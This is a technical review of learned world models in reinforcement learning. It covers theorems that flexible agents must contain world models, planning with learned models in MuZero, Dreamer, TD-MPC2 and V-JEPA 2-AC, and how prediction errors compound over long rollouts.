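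All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound did not apply to them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical basis for relaxing the worst-case condition. It also reduces prediction to two-way bets, and proves that low average regret (a small average shortfall from the best performance) is enough to recover an approximate transition function when the agent can see the full state.

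All the agents in the experiment were model-based. They estimated transition probabilities from their random movements and used them to place their bets, but the recovery method had access only to the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent known to have one, but not that an agent trained without a model acquires one. The argument that other agents must have one too depends on the proof.

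### Agents that choose at random or cannot see everything

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the whole state, and few practical agents fit that description. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that can choose at random has an easy way to avoid learning. By tossing a coin between the two bets, it achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes's result therefore requires δ to be less than one half. With m attempts, his bound is

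|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With a probability of 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, the largest possible error is about 0.19 for an agent that can randomize its choices, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. With 250 attempts, it is about 0.046, compared with 0.033. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. The result for an agent with δ = 0.9 therefore depends on the agent being unable to randomize.

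The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds even if the agent cannot tell any of the states apart. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve them without knowing it. With no deadline, moving at random is an optimal way to return for the next attempt, so the agent needs its knowledge of the environment only for the first move, when it places its bet. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities.

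Agents that see only part of their environment do need a memory of what they have seen. Nayebi proves that under partial observability, low regret requires both a memory that works like a set of beliefs and a predictive state, which is a summary of the past sufficient to predict future observations. For example, a robot that has just passed a closed door must behave differently from one that has passed an open door, even if both now face the same blank wall.

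### How general the agent has to be

The formal version of the maze goal "at most eight successes in ten attempts" lists all 1,013 sequences of successes and failures that satisfy it. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the agent might have to choose between reaching the cheese r times in a row and missing it on a single attempt. With P = 0.9, the chance of a run of 21 is 0.109 and of a run of 22 is 0.098, while the chance of a single miss is 0.1. A perfect agent therefore switches from the run to the miss at r = 22. From this switch alone, the observer can infer that P lies between about 0.897 and 0.901. The original bound for a perfect agent with 22 attempts allows an error of 0.064.

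In general, the error with these narrower goals shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n. The result also holds for imperfect deterministic agents, though for them Cifuentes's proof uses deeper goals and again requires δ to be less than one half. Richens and colleagues had used this type of bet in their experiment because it was simpler to set up.

Even so, the result depends heavily on the demand for generality. To recover a transition, the observer needs an agent that can handle a series of bets about that particular transition, and recovering the whole model requires an agent that can do this for every transition. Few agents that people would call flexible face anything like this. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food it now dislikes has shown that it links the lever with the food. Nobody has tested it on a choice between a run of 21 pellets and a single failure,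 and it might do badly. An agent that only has to choose between cheese and water as their values change needs to know where each turn leads, but its choices may reveal nothing about the rest of its surroundings.

The theorem is still informative, because the goals it requires are simple compared with what people expect of a general-purpose assistant. Richens and colleagues suspect that many other sets of tasks would work just as well. The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can guarantee good results there on long sequences of goals without learning more as it acts.

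### Information in a policy and its use in planning

Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could look up its actions in a table like the one for cheese and water, but with an entry for every history and goal. It would satisfy the theorem without ever predicting a state or planning, although whoever filled in the table presumably had to plan.

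Such a table would be impossibly large for any interesting environment, so a practical agent probably has to compute its actions more compactly. The theorem does not determine whether that computation is a rollout, a formula or something else, so researchers have also looked for planning inside networks that were given no model.

Goal depth also doesn't measure how far an agent simulates. A goal of depth 51 in the slippery maze involves 25 left turns and all the walking back between them, which could easily take more than a hundred steps. But the agent needs only an estimate of P and some arithmetic to place the right bet. The agents in the 20-state experiment worked this way. They compared one probability raised to a power with another, then followed a route to the state where the next attempt would happen. They needed a model to find the route, but they didn't need to simulate hundreds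 of steps to choose between the bets. The theorem therefore doesn't directly support the claim that flexible agents must run long simulations.

Richens and colleagues nonetheless conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that an agent cannot become general without acquiring information about how its environment works. It does not follow that engineers must build a separate model or train the agent to predict states, because a model-free method could produce the necessary policy, which would contain an implicit world model. They also argue that their result removes one of the main reasons for preferring model-free methods, since those methods do not avoid the difficulty of learning about the world. That seems fair, although it leaves open which kind of method learns this information more easily.

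The proof also leaves part of Brooks's position intact. The agent in the proof must bet with its first move, before it can observe how the slippery turn behaves, so an agent that used the world as its own model would have no observations to go on. If it could first practice the turn a hundred times without penalty, it could do well without prior knowledge. Sensing and reacting may be enough where information is easy to get and mistakes are easy to undo, but they are not enough for an agent that must get many unfamiliar goals right the first time.

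### Adapting when the environment changes

The theorem varies the goal but keeps the environment fixed, so it resembles the test in which an agent no longer wants the cheese, not the one in which someone swaps the doors. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) has an earlier result that deals with changes to the environment.

Suppose an agent looks at the pavement outside to decide whether to take an umbrella. Rain and wet pavements go together, and records of the two would look the same whether rain wets pavements or wet pavements cause rain. If the agent hears that a neighbour has just hosed the pavement, it should ignore the water. To adapt in this way, it needs to know that rain wets pavements and not the reverse, and the records alone do not provide that causal knowledge.

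Richens and Everitt prove that this holds generally. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. They consider interventions that set or shift a variable regardless of the others, as the neighbour's hose does. The agent knows which intervention occurred but cannot retrain. If it makes the best decision under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the diagram and probabilities for everything that affects its success, apart from a few finely tuned exceptions. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the diagram.

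The proof again uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the curtains are closed, and the agent wants an umbrella only if rain is more likely than not. The agent learns that a cloud-seeding plane will make it rain with probability 1 − q and otherwise have no effect. The overall chance of rain is then qP + (1 − q), where P is the natural chance. If the agent starts to take the umbrella when q falls to 0.625, the overall chance must then be one half, so P is 0.2. An observer can work out the rest of the network by mixing interventions on other variables in a similar way.

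The theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. For example, carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. A turn in a maze does affect where the agent ends up, so the theorem does not cover the swapped doors. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to such cases, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan did this for some sequential decisions in 2025. The 2026 paper also considers agents that are not told what has changed. These agents have only their own experience to rely on, so their memory must contain the necessary information about the world.

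Richens and colleagues point out that the two theorems together imply that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that can predict rain and wet pavements jointly, given its actions, can plan for any goal that involves them without knowing which causes the other at a given moment. It would need that causal knowledge to adapt if the environment changed, for example if a neighbour wet the pavement with a hose.

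## How agents choose actions with a learned model

An agent's policy can contain a world model without anyone knowing how the agent uses it to choose an action. When engineers build the model in, they can follow each step. The agent records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed in a log called a replay buffer. It then trains neural networks on this log to predict what comes next. Most designs compress each observation into a latent state, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and predict how an action changes that list. Predicting every pixel of a future camera image would be much harder, and most of the pixels are irrelevant to the choice.

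### Simulated rewards and a stored estimate

Most of these agents compare courses of action with some version of the same rule. The agent applies its model H times, adds up the rewards it predicts along the way, and adds a stored estimate of everything that comes later:

Score = Σ γʰ · R(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ · V(s_H)

The sum runs over the simulated steps h = 0, 1, …, H − 1, where H is the simulation horizon. R(sₕ, aₕ) is the predicted reward for taking action aₕ in state sₕ, and V(s_H) is the stored value of the state where the simulation stops. The agent looks for the sequence of actions with the highest score, takes its first action, and usually plans again from the state it reaches.

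The model, the reward predictor and the stored value all come from past training, but they go out of date in different ways. The model and the reward predictor describe single steps, so a correction to either one affects the next rollout that includes the corrected step. The stored value estimates the total reward over many future steps, under the rewards and policy that held during training, so correcting one step doesn't change it until the agent retrains it. With a horizon of H = 0, the agent relies on the stored value alone, as a model-free agent does. An agent that plans with the model but without a stored value ignores any reward beyond its horizon.

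The stored value often makes up most of the score. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step indefinitely, with γ = 0.99, for a discounted total of 100. An agent that simulates three steps predicts 2.97 of this itself and takes the other 97.03 from the stored value. It would have to simulate 69 steps to predict half the total itself. The stored value's large share matters less if every available action leads to states with similar stored values, because the simulated rewards then determine the choice.

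### MuZero's tree search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches ahead in games without being given their rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used a perfect simulator to compute the position each move would produce. MuZero replaces the simulator with three neural networks.

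The representation network turns recent observations into a hidden state. In Atari games, these observations are the last 32 frames and the actions that accompanied them. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value. To look three moves ahead, MuZero runs the representation network once and the dynamics network three times, without reconstructing a board or a screen.

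Before each move, MuZero builds a tree with the present hidden state at its root and actions as its branches. Each pass of the search starts at the root and works down the tree. At every state s on the way, it follows the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + ln((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q(s, a) is the average return after the action in earlier passes, and P(s, a) is the probability the prediction network gave it. N(s, a) is the number of earlier passes that took the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions from that state. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. Because c₂ is so large, the logarithm reaches only about 0.04 after 800 passes, and the bracket stays close to 1.25.

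The formula balances trying moves that have done well so far against trying moves the search has barely examined. Suppose values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Earlier passes have tried move A eight times, with an average of 0.5, and move B once, with a result of 0.4. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. A then scores 0.75 and B scores 1.15, so the next pass tries B, even though A has the higher average. If this pass returns 0, B's average drops to 0.2 and its score to 0.73. A now scores 0.76, so the search goes back to A.

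A pass ends when it takes an action that no earlier pass has tried from that state. MuZero runs the dynamics network once to get the new hidden state and its reward, and the prediction network once to get a policy and a value. It then works back up the path. For each action, it sums the discounted rewards from there to the new state, adds the new state's discounted value, and includes the total in that action's average, Q. This is the H-step rule with an H that varies from pass to pass, except that Q averages over passes instead of taking the best one. The average still moves towards the value of the best play because the passes concentrate on good branches. After 800 passes in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero chooses its move according to how often the passes took each action at the root.

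To train the networks, MuZero picks a moment from a logged game, computes the hidden state, and feeds in the next five actions that it actually took. At each of these steps it compares three predictions with targets from the log:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward MuZero actually received (Atari only) |
| Policy | The proportion of search passes that took each action at that point in the game |
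| Value | The final result in a board game; in Atari, the next ten rewards plus the discounted value from a later search |

The policy target trains the network to imitate the moves that search finds, which are better than those the network would choose unaided, so the next search starts from a better network. None of the targets requires a hidden state to match a real screen or board. MuZero therefore learns a value-equivalent model, which has to predict rewards and values correctly but not states. Its predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate for policies unlike those that generated its training data.

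In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and reached a median of 2,041 per cent of the human score across 57 Atari games, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best previous model-free agent. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much the search contributes. Longer searches made the program much stronger at Go, but in Atari the trained network played well with no search at all, and extra search helped only slightly, and only up to about 100 passes.

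The search had a larger effect on learning. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with a model-free one and kept the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Much of the model's benefit to MuZero in Atari therefore seems to come from training a better policy, which the agent can use even without searching.

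### Dreamer's imagined practice

Dreamer goes further and uses its rollouts only for training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state consists of a running memory of what has happened so far and a description of the current observation. When the agent has a real observation, an encoder network computes the description from the observation and the memory. In imagined rollouts, a predictor network predicts the description from the memory alone. Training brings the two networks' outputs closer together.

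Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and a decoder reconstructs the observation from the latent state. Because of the decoder, Dreamer's states have to retain details that MuZero's may lack, including ones that have never affected the reward. If one of those details later affects the reward, Dreamer's model may already represent it.

Dreamer learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts of 16 steps. It takes a moment from the log and encodes it. An actor network, which is the agent's policy, picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the actor picks again. A critic network estimates the value of each imagined state under the current actor. Dreamer then works backwards from the end of the rollout to calculate a return for each step:

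Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ · [(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the last step, the return is just the critic's estimate. The parameter λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how soon the calculation relies on the critic. With λ = 1, the calculation adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only at the end, as in the H-step rule. With λ = 0, it uses the critic after a single reward. Intermediate values blend the estimates from rollouts of every length.

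Training makes the actor more likely to choose imagined actions that lead to higher returns than the critic estimated, and less likely to choose those that lead to lower returns. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. The critic learns to predict the returns. Since the discount factor γ is 0.997, about 95 per cent of the total value of a steady reward would come from beyond the sixteenth step, so the actor's long-range behaviour depends heavily on the critic.

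When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it. It still runs the encoder and the memory to estimate its current state, but it doesn't simulate future states. This is background planning, in which rollouts during training improve a policy that later acts without them. MuZero uses decision-time planning, searching before each move. Zhu also distinguishes between using a world model to plan at the moment of choice and using it to generate simulated experience for reinforcement learning.

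An agent can combine search with learning, as MuZero does when it trains its network on the results of earlier searches. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, also repeats the search on old games with its latest network, which gives it fresh training targets without playing new games.

DreamerV3 used one set of training settings for more than 150 tasks. In 2023 it became the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons.

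### Learning Minecraft from recordings

DreamerV3 learned Minecraft by playing it. Learning this way is impractical for agents such as robots, which could break things while learning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained its successor, Dreamer 4, entirely from recordings. These contained 2,541 hours of Minecraft video from paid players, along with their mouse movements and key presses. The agent first played the game when the researchers tested it.

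Training had three phases. First, a two-billion-parameter network learned to compress the video and predict how it continues after each action. The researchers then extended this network to predict what the players did and what rewards they earned in each of 20 tasks, such as mining a particular material. Finally, they trained the policy inside the model, starting each rollout from a recorded moment and updating only the policy and the value estimate. A penalty for acting too differently from the human players kept the policy's behaviour reasonable.

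Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour episodes of Minecraft, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 reached each milestone up to the stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven episodes. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and learned to imitate the human players in Dreamer 4's training data made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. An older imitation agent from OpenAI, which had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, usually got no further than making sticks.

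The best evidence for background planning comes from comparing Dreamer 4 before and after it practiced in imagination. After the second phase, the agent had the same world model but only imitated people. Imagined practice raised its success rates and made it faster, with larger gains on harder milestones. The world model also helped with imitation, which worked better starting from the world model's internal representations than from Gemma 3's.

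These results don't show that Dreamer 4 simulates very far ahead. Its world model has a memory of 9.6 seconds, and with a γ of 0.997 per action, a reward one minute away is discounted to less than 3 per cent of its full value. A diamond 24,000 actions away is worth practically nothing. During the test, the researchers guided the agent with a fixed sequence of tasks that led up to the diamond. Carrying out each task from raw images is a considerable achievement, but Dreamer 4 didn't have to work out that an iron pickaxe comes before a diamond. Hafner and colleagues list finding such intermediate goals automatically as future work. They also describe the model as far from a full copy of the game, because its memory is short and it sometimes shows the wrong items in the inventory.

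### Sampling action sequences and replanning

A robot arm can move by any amount in many directions, so a planner can't list its actions as branches of a tree. Model-predictive control instead tests sequences of actions in the model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. The method is much older than deep learning. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) combined it with a learned latent state and a learned estimate of the future reward after each sequence ends, in an agent called TD-MPC.

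*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) scaled up the method. Its agent has an encoder, a dynamics network, a reward predictor, a value network and a policy. Unlike Dreamer, it has no decoder. It learns to predict the latent state that the encoder computes from the next observation, along with the reward and the value.

At each step, TD-MPC2 plans in roughly this way:

1. It starts with a bell curve for each action in a three-step plan, centred on what remains of the previous plan.
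2. It draws action sequences from these curves and adds 24 that its policy suggests, for a total of 512.
3. It runs each sequence through the model and scores it with the H-step rule, where H = 3.
4. It keeps the 64 best and moves the curves towards them, with more weight on higher scores.
5. After six rounds of drawing and scoring, it takes the first action and discards the rest, except as a starting point for the next plan.

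The agent therefore scores 3,072 short sequences before every action, and more if the body it controls has many joints. Episodes last 500 steps in many of its tests, so the agent simulates less than one per cent of an episode at a time. Such short simulations are enough only because the value network has learned from experience what usually follows. Hansen and colleagues point out that, without the network's value estimates, the planner would find only locally good behaviour.

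In 2023, TD-MPC2 beat DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method across 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for every task. The August 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but notes that robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks remain open problems. TD-MPC2's planner uses only the score of each action sequence it samples. *Dream-MPC* (2026) instead uses gradients, which indicate how the score would change if each action changed slightly, so its planner can improve a sequence directly.

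Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC uses the same loop on real robot arms, but without rewards. Its encoder first learned from a large collection of videos by predicting missing parts (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). A second network then learned how a robot's movements change the encoder's output, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. These recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for tasks or success.

A person gives the robot a task by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph, samples action sequences, and predicts the latent state at the end of each. It then ranks the sequences by how close the predicted state is to the encoded photograph, and samples more densely around the closest ones over several rounds. After moving the arm once, it takes a new camera image and replans. In three reaching tests, the arm got within 4 centimetres of its target in laboratories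 that did not appear in the training data.

In terms of the H-step rule, V-JEPA 2-AC has no reward term, and the distance to the photograph replaces the stored value. Distance is a poor guide when a task requires a detour. For example, to move a cup across a table, the arm has to go to the cup first, which may take it away from its final position. The researchers therefore gave the robot three photographs for pick-and-place tasks, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. The robot worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. As with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, people supplied the order of the sub-goals.

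### When the reward changes

Suppose the cheese in the maze has gone stale, and the agent's reward predictor already assigns it the new value of 1. Whether the agent now turns right depends on when it plans.

A background planner like DreamerV3 still turns left, because it doesn't use the reward predictor when it acts. To change its choice, it first has to practise in imagination. At the same learning rate, it must imagine eating the stale food as many times as a model-free agent must actually eat it. It can therefore avoid mistakes in the real maze only if it has time to practise between learning of the change and making its next choice.

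Dreamer 4 can switch immediately among its 20 tasks because its policy takes the task as an input and has already been trained on all of them. For a new task, it would need examples of the new reward and more training inside its world model.

A decision-time planner can respond immediately to changes within its horizon, H. In the maze with passages, H must be at least 2. TD-MPC2, with H = 3, would respond immediately to a new reward up to three steps ahead but would rely on old values beyond that. Its results on new tasks are consistent with this. Hansen and colleagues trained an agent on 70 tasks and adapted it to ten others, one of which required a simulated walker to run instead of walk. The agent scored about twice as well as one that started from scratch, but only after another 20,000 steps of experience, while retraining all its networks.

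Past training also affects which futures a planner examines. In MuZero's selection formula, an untried move starts with an estimated value (Q) of zero. If the network gives it a probability of 0.01 and the favourite move averages 0.5, the untried move's score is still below 0.4 after 800 passes, so the search never tries it. (During training, MuZero adds random noise to the probabilities, which makes this less likely.) If a new goal made this the best move, the search would still miss it, even if the model could predict its result perfectly. In board games, MuZero doesn't predict rewards, so an engineer who wanted it to play for a draw would have to retrain or replace its stored values.

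V-JEPA 2-AC has no stored values that a new goal could make outdated. When it is given a photograph of a new goal, it pursues that goal from its next movement, without practice. But it has no estimate of what happens beyond its short simulation, and it depends on people to break longer tasks into pieces. To adapt as quickly to distant goals, an agent would need to update its long-range values immediately or have a model that stays accurate over many more steps.

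## How far ahead a learned model can usefully simulate

Engineers usually train a model to predict one step at a time from real states. In a rollout, the model receives a real state only at the start. After that, its input is its own previous prediction, including any errors. Suppose a model of a robot in a corridor shifts the robot's predicted position an extra centimetre to the left at every step. After fifty steps, the predicted position is half a metre off and may be inside the wall. The training data contains no such states, so the next prediction could be almost anything.

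If a model is right 99 per cent of the time at each step and its errors are independent, a 100-step rollout has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no error. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real errors are rarely independent. In the corridor, one error makes the next more likely, but elsewhere errors can fade, as when a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. A planner can also tolerate some errors, because it only has to rank the available actions correctly.

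In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of hopping by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and ran the same actions through a learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further and further apart, and the regular rhythm of the hops broke down. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists such compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

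### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong a value can be when an agent computes it with an imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and for a single policy followed in both the real environment and the model:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

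V is the true value of a state and V̂ is its value according to the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward. ε_T is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess, so a model that wrongly sends the agent to another room one time in a hundred has ε_T = 0.02.

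The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. It is also the largest value a state can have. Between the same two settings, the transition term rises from 45ε_T to 4,950ε_T. With ε_T = 0.02, that is a rise from 9 per cent of the maximum value to 99 per cent. The reward term grows only in proportion to the maximum value, which is why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats reward errors as less severe.

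A possible error of 99 per cent says almost nothing, and Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma exaggerates. It lets the misplaced probability build up at every step until it exceeds the total. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions over states overlap. With ε_T = 0.02, at least 99 per cent of the overlap survives each step, so at least 37 per cent is left after 100 steps. This leads to a smaller bound:

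|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With perfect reward predictions and ε_T = 0.02, the largest possible error is now about 8 per cent of the maximum value at γ = 0.9 and 50 per cent at γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound can be lower. In their case, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model predicts a 1 per cent chance per step of moving to a state with no reward. This error acts as extra discounting and, at γ = 0.99, shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training models differently, since better analysis cannot shrink the bound much more.

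### Why planning favours the model's mistakes

The lemma concerns a fixed policy. A planner instead compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the prediction is too high. Suppose a planner compares 512 equally good plans, the number TD-MPC2 compares in each round. If the predicted scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score will be too high by about 3 on average. Comparing more plans makes the overestimate larger.

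Training a policy inside a model carries the same risk, which researchers call model exploitation. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through the corner of a wall, a policy trained in it for long enough will learn to head for that corner.

MuZero partly avoids this because its policy network steers the search towards familiar moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that without this guidance, search with the learned model did much worse than search with the true model in Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Extra simulations did not quickly close the gap.

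### Short rollouts, ensembles and replanning

The most direct remedy is to stop the rollout early and rely on a value estimate for the rest. Janner and colleagues made this practical in 2019 with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO starts each rollout at a real state drawn from the log and runs the model for only a few steps. The starting state can come from any stage of the task, so short rollouts can cover the later stages. Earlier methods often started at the beginning of the task and needed long rollouts to get that far. A standard model-free algorithm then trains MBPO's policy and value estimates on the imagined steps.

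Under the first bound that Janner and colleagues derived for MBPO's rollouts, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. This bound assumes that the model's accuracy falls steeply as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They measured a gentler decline, especially with plenty of data, and under a revised bound short rollouts are better than none if the model is accurate enough.

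*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced the MBPO algorithm, compared several rollout lengths on Hopper, where a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. The best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Keeping them at one step retained much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but rollouts of that length trained a worse policy, and at 500 steps the predictions were too poor for effective learning. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as its model-free counterpart did after 3 million. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later replaced the fixed schedule with rollouts that adapt to where the model seems reliable.

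An agent can judge how reliable a prediction is by training several networks on different samples of the log and checking whether they agree. MBPO picks one of its networks at random for each prediction, so a policy can't exploit the errors of any single network for long. Other methods subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five networks score one plan at 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, for an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and all five score a second plan at 4.5. The first plan has the higher average, but subtracting the standard deviation lowers its score to 3, below the second plan's 4.5. The check fails when all the networks make the same error. The penalty also discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states, even though the best route may lead through them after a change of goal.

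Replanning after every action is another way to limit the damage from model errors. Each new plan starts from a real observation, so errors build up only over the length of one plan. This helps little if the first action is an irreversible mistake whose consequences appear only after the plan ends. Repeated searches also take a lot of computation, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists as a limitation of MuZero, alongside errors that can bias its search over long horizons.

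The environment may also keep changing while the agent searches. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies agents that must learn how long to plan under these conditions. Such an agent commits to its next few actions and searches from the state they will lead to. The method computes that state with a perfect simulator. An agent with a learned model would have to start its search from a predicted state, and would lose part of the advantage of replanning.

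### Predicting many steps at once

A model that predicts the state 300 steps ahead in a single calculation does not have to take its own output as input. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) describes an agent built on this principle. It controls a simulated workstation in a car factory and saves energy by switching parallel machines off when they are not needed. Machines fail and parts arrive at random, so the result of any single switch is mostly noise. The agent judges its performance over the previous eight hours, which can include thousands of actions.

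The agent has a policy network, which chooses actions, and a generative model made of three other networks. An encoder compresses the current observation into a latent state. A transition network takes this state and a summary of the policy network, and predicts the latent state 300 steps later if the policy stays the same. A decoder turns that prediction into an expected observation. Each training example contains an observation, a summary of the policy, and what the agent observed 300 steps later.

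To improve its policy, the agent calculates the expected free energy of the predicted outcome, the quantity active inference uses to score plans. It then adjusts the policy network to lower this score. The agent does not use tree search, and after training it needs only one such adjustment every 300 steps to keep planning.

Over a simulated month, the agent used 12.49 per cent less energy than machines left running all the time, and lost 2.59 per cent of production. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues compare this with earlier results from a model-free agent, DQN, at seven settings that balance energy against output. DQN saved at most 10.87 per cent. At five of the settings it lost less production than the agent did, but saved at most 7.72 per cent. The agent still learned useful policies when a single prediction covered 1,000 steps. The evidence comes from one simulated factory, and the month-long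 test used the instance of the agent that had performed best in earlier evaluations.

The design also loses some of the flexibility of a step-by-step model. If one machine starts to break down more often, a planner with a one-step model can update the breakdown rate and run the model again. A 300-step prediction combines the old breakdown rate with everything else that happens in the interval, so the agent has to relearn the prediction from outcomes 300 steps apart. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues leave rapid adaptation to changing conditions for future work.

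### Planning over sub-goals

Sub-goals allow a compromise between simulating one step ahead and simulating 300. In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action, such as "go to the door", that a planner can treat as a single choice. *OptionZero* (2025) adds learned options to MuZero, so one branch of the search tree can cover several actions.

Grouping steps into options helps because the agent can use feedback to correct itself while carrying out each option. Grouping alone does not make predictions more accurate. If each step is predicted correctly 99 per cent of the time, a prediction of ten steps is right about 90 per cent of the time, and a prediction of ten such groups in a row about 37 per cent. But a robot on its way to a door can see when it drifts off course and correct itself, so it may reach the door 99 times in 100 even though nobody could have predicted its exact path.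 A plan of ten options like this works about 90 per cent of the time. The planner needs to know only where each option ends, but someone or something must first find suitable sub-goals. People supplied them for both Dreamer 4 and Meta's robot arm.

### What search depth adds to MuZero

MBPO's results favour short rollouts, but MuZero plays Go better with longer searches. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues investigated this apparent contradiction in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) by removing parts of MuZero's planning in eight tasks. Three involved controlling simulated bodies, three were Pac-Man-like or other arcade games, and the other two were Go on a small board and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck.

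MuZero uses search to produce training targets and to choose actions, both while gathering experience and when tested. The median scores below are scaled so that an untrained agent scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

| Where the agent searched more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7 |
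| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the test | 100 |

Most of the benefit thus came from search during training. When tested without search, six of the eight agents still scored at least 87. The exceptions were Go, at 55.5, and Acrobot, at 32.6. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright and receives no reward until it succeeds.

Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the search during training to one, two, three or five steps, or set no limit, and tested the resulting policies without search. In most tasks the depth made little difference, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search did help in those two games, most clearly in Go, and also in Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man. In Minipacman, a small maze game, it made the policy worse. Even the searches with no set limit were fairly shallow, because each simulation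 adds only one state to the tree. The simulation budgets capped the depth at 10 steps in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban and 150 in Go, so the experiment did not test rollouts of several hundred steps.

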